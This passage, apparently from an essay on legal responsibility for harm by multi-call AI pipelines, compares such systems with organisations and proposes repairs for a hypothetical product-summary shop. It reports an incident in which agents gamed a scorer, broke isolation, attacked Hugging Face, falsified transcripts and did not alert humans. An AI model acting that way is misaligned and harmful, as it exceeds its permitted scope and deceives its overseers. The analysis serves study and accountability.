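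Most calls have no information from earlier calls unless the scaffold supplies it. A human reviewer who read about a burned child in March would probably still be looking for hot casings in April, but a new call could lack that information, so an AI system can lose a warning more easily than a company can. But calls also can't gradually become more tolerant of a danger, as NASA's managers did, unless the change is preserved in stored text, the current input or the model's weights. That should make some kinds of drift rarer. Drift in stored text is also easier to detect, because an investigator can compare dated copies of the text but has no such record of what a NASA manager considered normal in 1983.

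Employees overhear conversations and can ask questions nobody assigned them. Requests for pictures of the shuttle Columbia's wing, for example, went out by three routes, though managers stopped them all. A call usually receives only what the orchestrator and scaffold send it, so one routing rule can keep a fact from every reviewer. This makes harm by innocent calls more likely, whether or not anyone intended the rule to have that effect, and the calls' inputs may give no sign that anything is missing. But an outside investigator can find the gap more easily than in a company, because a complete log shows what each call received, whereas employees forget what they knew or lie about it.

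An investigator can also replay a call or remove it from the system, which is impossible with an employee's past decision. These tests make the cause of harm much easier to establish if the records are complete and genuine, though they don't prevent harm by themselves.

Finally, a developer can train a model on the whole system's results. A company can promote its most successful salesman, but it can't copy his habits into all its staff overnight. Training on winning texts can teach a model to exaggerate in order to win, so harm that began without a motive can continue with one. The harm's origin is then harder to trace, because nobody can read a habit in the model's weights the way they can read a line on a style page, and an investigator can compare the old and new versions only if the developer kept both. Retraining can also improve every participant at once, which may be why working in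 a team hardly lowered Claude Opus 4.5's ethics scores in the consultancy experiment.

### When the parts share the aim: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those later joined the attack.

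METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They read transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the reasons an automated analysis found for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

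| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

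For about 60% of these agents, the main reason was to understand the program that scored their exercises. They wanted to pass by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got the answer.

Many also knew that the attack was not part of their task. One agent acknowledged this in its reasoning, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part on ethical grounds and a few that limited what they did. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

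These agents knew what they were doing, unlike Employee A, who did not know the fact that made the certificate false. The attack served an aim the agents had adopted, so they had a matching motive, even though the exercise had supplied the original objective. The message board let them achieve things that an agent working alone probably could not have, but their own aims are enough to explain the attack, without a further goal that belonged only to the group.

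The figure of 700 out of 1,200 covers only agents that used the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so it doesn't measure how often such agents would attack a company if they could. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined.

The rate could be this high because the agents influenced one another, or because copies of one model reacted in the same way to the same opportunity. METR suggests that shared context may explain how agents understood very cryptic messages from one another. An investigator could test the two explanations by replaying the moment when an agent joined, after removing all signs that other agents were participating. METR could not do this for the main model involved because it had no access to that model. The other model named in the investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about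 5% of the activity, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found this only in small tests. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the large volume of material, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not check the classification of reasons in detail, and an agent's written reasoning can be a rationalization. Still, the main finding fits what the agents did, since they spent days studying the scorer before they turned to Hugging Face. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to answer that question too.

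### Which findings about companies carry over

Lost information carries over most directly, because it depends only on which participant has which fact, as with the software team that recommended fake news. Selection carries over too. Alchian designed his argument about firms to require no assumption about what businesspeople want, and choosing among five drafts by score works the same way whether people or models wrote them. The normalization of deviance carries over only in part. Stored precedents can loosen a standard in either kind of organization, but a manager also gradually grows comfortable after seeing many safe launches, and this has no clear equivalent in a call with no experience of them.

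Explanations that depend on human feelings need separate evidence before they are applied to AI systems. People who choose not to learn an inconvenient fact, even when it is free, may want to go on thinking of themselves as fair, but a model that leaves a file unopened may only be following a narrow instruction. An investigator would have better evidence of motivated ignorance if the model opened similar files and avoided only those that might oblige it to give up a reward.

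Some of METR's findings look like evidence of loyalty. Agents on the message board gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, and one of them reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." By contrast, employees often protect their own position at the group's expense. But this agent thought its chances might already be close to zero, so it may have given up little. An investigator could replay such decisions with the agent's chances restored, and then with the beneficiaries described as strangers working on unrelated tasks. An agent that still made the sacrifice for its peers but not for strangers would show something like loyalty.

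A prompt that threatens a model with replacement also shows how much someone cares about the result. If the model then behaves worse, an investigator could easily read fear into the transcript, when the emphasis on the result may be the cause. The investigator can check by replacing the threat with a plain statement that the result is very important. If the model misleads people just as often, the emphasis is enough to explain its behavior.

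## Assigning responsibility and correcting the system

On March 6, 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized. The official death toll is 193 (UK government, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*). The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers on shore had turned down captains' requests for a warning light. A judicial inquiry severely criticized the company for "the disease of sloppiness," a phrase that *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) repeats.

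In 1989 prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven individuals with manslaughter. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) explains why the trial collapsed. An English court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to embody the company was also guilty. This rule, called the identification doctrine, is narrower than respondeat superior, under which any employee's guilt can be enough. The judge found too little evidence against the five most senior defendants, so he told the jury to acquit them and the company. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

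Diamantis blames respondeat superior for the result, but under that rule the assistant bosun's guilt might have been enough to convict the company. The trial also did not establish his claim that no employee was grossly negligent, because the judge never ruled on the evidence against the two junior men.

The Law Commission recognized that the doctrine favored companies that spread power among many managers. Critics told the Commission that this gave unscrupulous companies a reason to decentralize responsibility for safety. At the ferry company, no single person had been responsible for safety. By 1996, English prosecutors had brought only four manslaughter cases against companies and had won one, against a one-man firm.

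### Judging how a company is run

Parliament changed the rule with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. An organization is now guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of its duty of care, meaning conduct that falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, an organization is not liable for a death that happens despite reasonable safeguards. The way senior managers run the activities must be a substantial element of the breach, but no individual has to be guilty of a crime. A jury could therefore consider the decision to refuse a warning light without having to find that the person who made that decision committed manslaughter.

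Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 applies a similar idea to intent. Prosecutors can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offense, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required employees to obey the law. Culture here includes the company's attitudes, policies, rules and practices. An employee must still have carried out the prohibited act, but need not have had the guilty mind. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, August 2026) still described this approach as something Australia "has experimented with."

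Since September 1, 2025, the UK has taken a different approach to fraud by making a large organization criminally liable if someone acting for it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organization can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Comsure's *Joint SFO-CPS Corporate Prosecution Guidance on “FAILURE TO PREVENT FRAUD” OFFENCE* (2025) defines "large" as meeting at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and a balance sheet above £18 million. The law helps when prosecutors can find a fraudulent employee but can't connect the fraud to the company's leaders. It doesn't cover the false certificate, because neither Employee A nor Employee B committed fraud.

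A year later, prosecutors had not used the offense in any publicized case, according to Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026). This is weak evidence that the offense doesn't work, because such cases take years. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) reports that Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs under an older bribery law, after an eight-year investigation. A similar offense covering tax evasion has existed since 2017, but Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) reports that the tax authority first prosecuted a company for it in August 2025.

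The law firm Clifford Chance expects prosecutors often to prefer another route, which is to attribute a senior person's crime to the company. Since June 29, 2026, this has been easier to do for any offense, and prosecutors need not show that the crime was meant to benefit the company. But they still have to find a person who committed a crime. If everyone involved in the invented heater summary were innocent, neither the fraud offense nor the new attribution rule would cover it, and the 2007 Act applies only when someone dies.

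### Proposals for cases without a guilty employee

Thomas argues in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* that respondeat superior misses the cases in which we have most reason to blame the organization. Different employees may each commit one part of a crime, their contributions may be impossible to separate, or an algorithm may have made the decision. He expects such cases to be common because organizations exist to combine people's work into something none of them could produce alone. He also thinks the rule helps explain why prosecutors mostly pursue very small firms. He considers direct liability as one remedy, which would hold a company responsible for its own wrong instead of an employee's.

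In his 2016 article, Diamantis proposes that jurors infer a company's state of mind the way they infer a person's, by looking for the best explanation of what it did in the circumstances. He cites research showing that people use the same mental processes to judge companies and individuals. Under this approach, the jury in the ferry case could have considered the open doors and the refused warning lights together. The approach is riskier with AI systems, where a selector can produce a pattern that looks deliberate. A juror who learned only that the shop's pipeline left serious hazards out of 210 of 1,000 summaries might well infer an intent to deceive. The juror would also need to know what the replays and the random-selector test had found.

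Diamantis's later proposal concerns when a company counts as knowing something. He points out that someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether they have five dollars, but doesn't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Under his proposal, whether a company knows something would depend on how much it would cost to put the information together and how well similar companies would do with the same information. The shop could have sent its reviewer the hazard notes for $3 a month, so the low cost would count heavily against it. If other shops' reviewers routinely caught such hazards, a court would have good grounds to say that the shop knew.

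Slabe describes another proposal by Diamantis, to treat an AI system as an employee of the company that controls it and benefits from it. Courts would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. For a composite system, they would first have to decide what counts as the employee. If each call is an employee, the shop has many innocent employees and the original gap remains. If the whole pipeline is the employee, the court must infer its motive from a pattern, with the same risk of error as before.

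Slabe objects that this proposal would ignore how careful the company had been, and he suggests a new offense instead. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system, even if only for internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Nobody would have to prove what the system knew or wanted, so the offense could cover harm caused by individually innocent calls.

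He had in mind cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. The shop is a harder case because it built its pipeline around another company's model. If "AI system" means the pipeline, the shop developed and deployed it. If it means the model, the provider developed it and the shop deployed it, so perhaps neither company did both. A law meant to cover composite systems would have to settle which meaning applies.

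A common objection to rules of this kind is that they punish companies for poor communication. The Bank of New England made this complaint when the trial judge let jurors combine what its employees knew. Diamantis shares the worry, writing that prosecutors can charge a company with knowing something when it was merely negligent in handling information. The objection is sound when the crime requires knowledge or intent, because a conviction misdescribes a company whose offices only failed to share information. It is weaker against Slabe's offense, which he describes as in substance a negligence offense with the burden of proof reversed. A conviction for that offense would accurately condemn the company for taking careless precautions.

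Such rules can still be wasteful. Diamantis notes in his 2019 article that JPMorgan had three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents, and a company may adopt procedures mainly because they will look good in court. Clifford Chance advises companies to ask whether they test their fraud controls in practice or merely document them, and the shop should ask the same about its repairs.

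### Repairs for each cause

| Cause | Repair | How it can fail | Measurement that would show the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Copy the full constraint, and the facts needed to apply it, into every sub-task | A call has the constraint but lacks the space or authority to act on it | Add known hazards to test products and record where each one disappears |
| Drift | Compare current outputs with a fixed written standard | Whoever applies the standard becomes more lenient | Regrade the same old outputs every few months and count the changed verdicts |
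| Deliberate division | Record who withheld what, from whom and why | Someone gives a false reason or makes the decision off the record | Give some reviewers the whole file and count the extra hazards they report |
| Selection | Score truthfulness as well as approval | Drafts pass the truthfulness check but still mislead readers | Ask readers what hazards they think the product has |

The shop's constraint might be "Tell buyers about any hazard in the notes that could injure someone." The scaffold should copy this sentence word for word at each handover. If a model rewords it instead and preserves the full meaning 95% of the time, the full meaning survives four handovers only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The reviewing call also needs the power to stop publication, because in the consultancy experiment some agents objected and the others went ahead anyway.

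The writing calls need a word limit that leaves enough room to follow the constraint. In the replays, a 250-word limit reduced the share of drafts that omitted the casing to 4.5%. The shop also has to repair the selector, because it chooses from five drafts. If it always chose a draft that omitted the casing when one was available, the shop would still publish such a draft about 21% of the time (1 − 0.955⁵).

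To prevent drift, the shop should keep its written standard where no call can edit it. The judgment of the person who applies the standard can still drift. If a reviewer rejected 40 of 100 summaries in the first month and rejects only 28 of the same 100 today under the same standard, the reviewer has become more lenient. If the shop has good reason to change the standard, such as a new type of battery with new hazards, a named person should approve the change, give a reason other than reader approval, and keep the old version.

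A record of who withheld what is reliable only if the people who fill it in are honest. The manager who cut the reviewer's input would have entered "cost" as the reason. The entry would be much more informative if it also had to list the alternatives the manager had refused, including the programmer's $3 offer. The shop can also test the routing rule by giving reviewers the whole file for some summaries. If they report hazards in 1% of summaries when they get the usual input and in 12% when they get the whole file, the rule is hiding hazards, whatever reason the manager gave. This test can't reveal facts that nobody collected, so the shop should also compare the file with outside sources, such as the reasons customers give for returning products.

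A truthfulness check in the selector protects less as the number of drafts grows. Suppose 8% of drafts leave out a serious hazard and the check catches 90% of those, so 0.8% of all drafts omit a hazard and still pass. If the drafts are independent and the selector always prefers a draft of this kind, it publishes one for 3.9% of products when there are five drafts per product (1 − 0.992⁵) and for 40% when there are 64. If the writing calls and the check use the same model, the check may also miss the omissions those calls are most likely to make.

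The check can also lead the system to select a different kind of misleading text. A draft that ends by saying the casing "may feel warm" might pass, although few parents would understand from it that the heater could burn a child. The shop therefore needs to test readers' understanding separately and not judge the repair by the check's own score.

### A case record for the safety-summary pipeline

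Before closing the case, the investigator reads the 31 reports the reviewing call had made when the manager restricted its input. Suppose 24 described real hazards that the summaries had left out, seven were false alarms, and the manager had replied to all 31. Then it is hard to believe the manager honestly thought the reviewer was wasting time. Restricting the input stopped the reviewer from reporting omissions, though it didn't cause the writing calls to make them.

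The record begins with the finding that the pipeline's summaries regularly misled buyers about serious hazards in a way that raised reader approval, which is system-level deception. The replays gave no sign that a writing or reviewing call had a matching motive to deceive, though a weak one is possible. The manager probably had a motive for keeping the reviewer ignorant.

| Cause | Evidence | Responsible | Repair | Retest |
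|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120-word limit | 84 of 200 drafts left out the casing, but only 9 of 200 with a 250-word limit | The product team, which set the limit with no sign that it foresaw the effect | 250 words for any product with a serious hazard | Passed: 8 of 200 new drafts leave out the casing |
| Approval score | 210 of 1,000 published summaries left out a serious hazard; random choice would have published about 80 | The shop, which never tested what the score favored | The selector rejects drafts that fail a hazard check | Passed: 26 of 1,000 leave out a serious hazard, and 183 of 200 test readers know the casing can burn |
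| Reviewer's restricted input | With the complaint and wider instructions, the reviewer mentioned the casing in 194 of 200 replays; the manager refused a $3 alternative | The manager, for probable willful blindness, and the shop as employer | The reviewer receives all hazard notes and can stop publication; a second person approves routing changes | Passed: the reviewer stops 94 of 100 summaries with planted omissions |
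| Loosened style page | The threshold rose from 10 to 26.5 reports per 10,000 buyers, so summaries no longer had to mention the kettle's loose handle | The shop, which let a call change the threshold without supervision | Original page restored and locked | Failed: 131 of 200 drafts mention the handle, compared with 190 at launch |

Restoring the page could not undo the effect of the model update, so the investigator keeps that item open. The shop can try another model, or it can have the scaffold list every hazard above the threshold and reject any draft that leaves one out. After either change, it can rerun the same 200-draft test.
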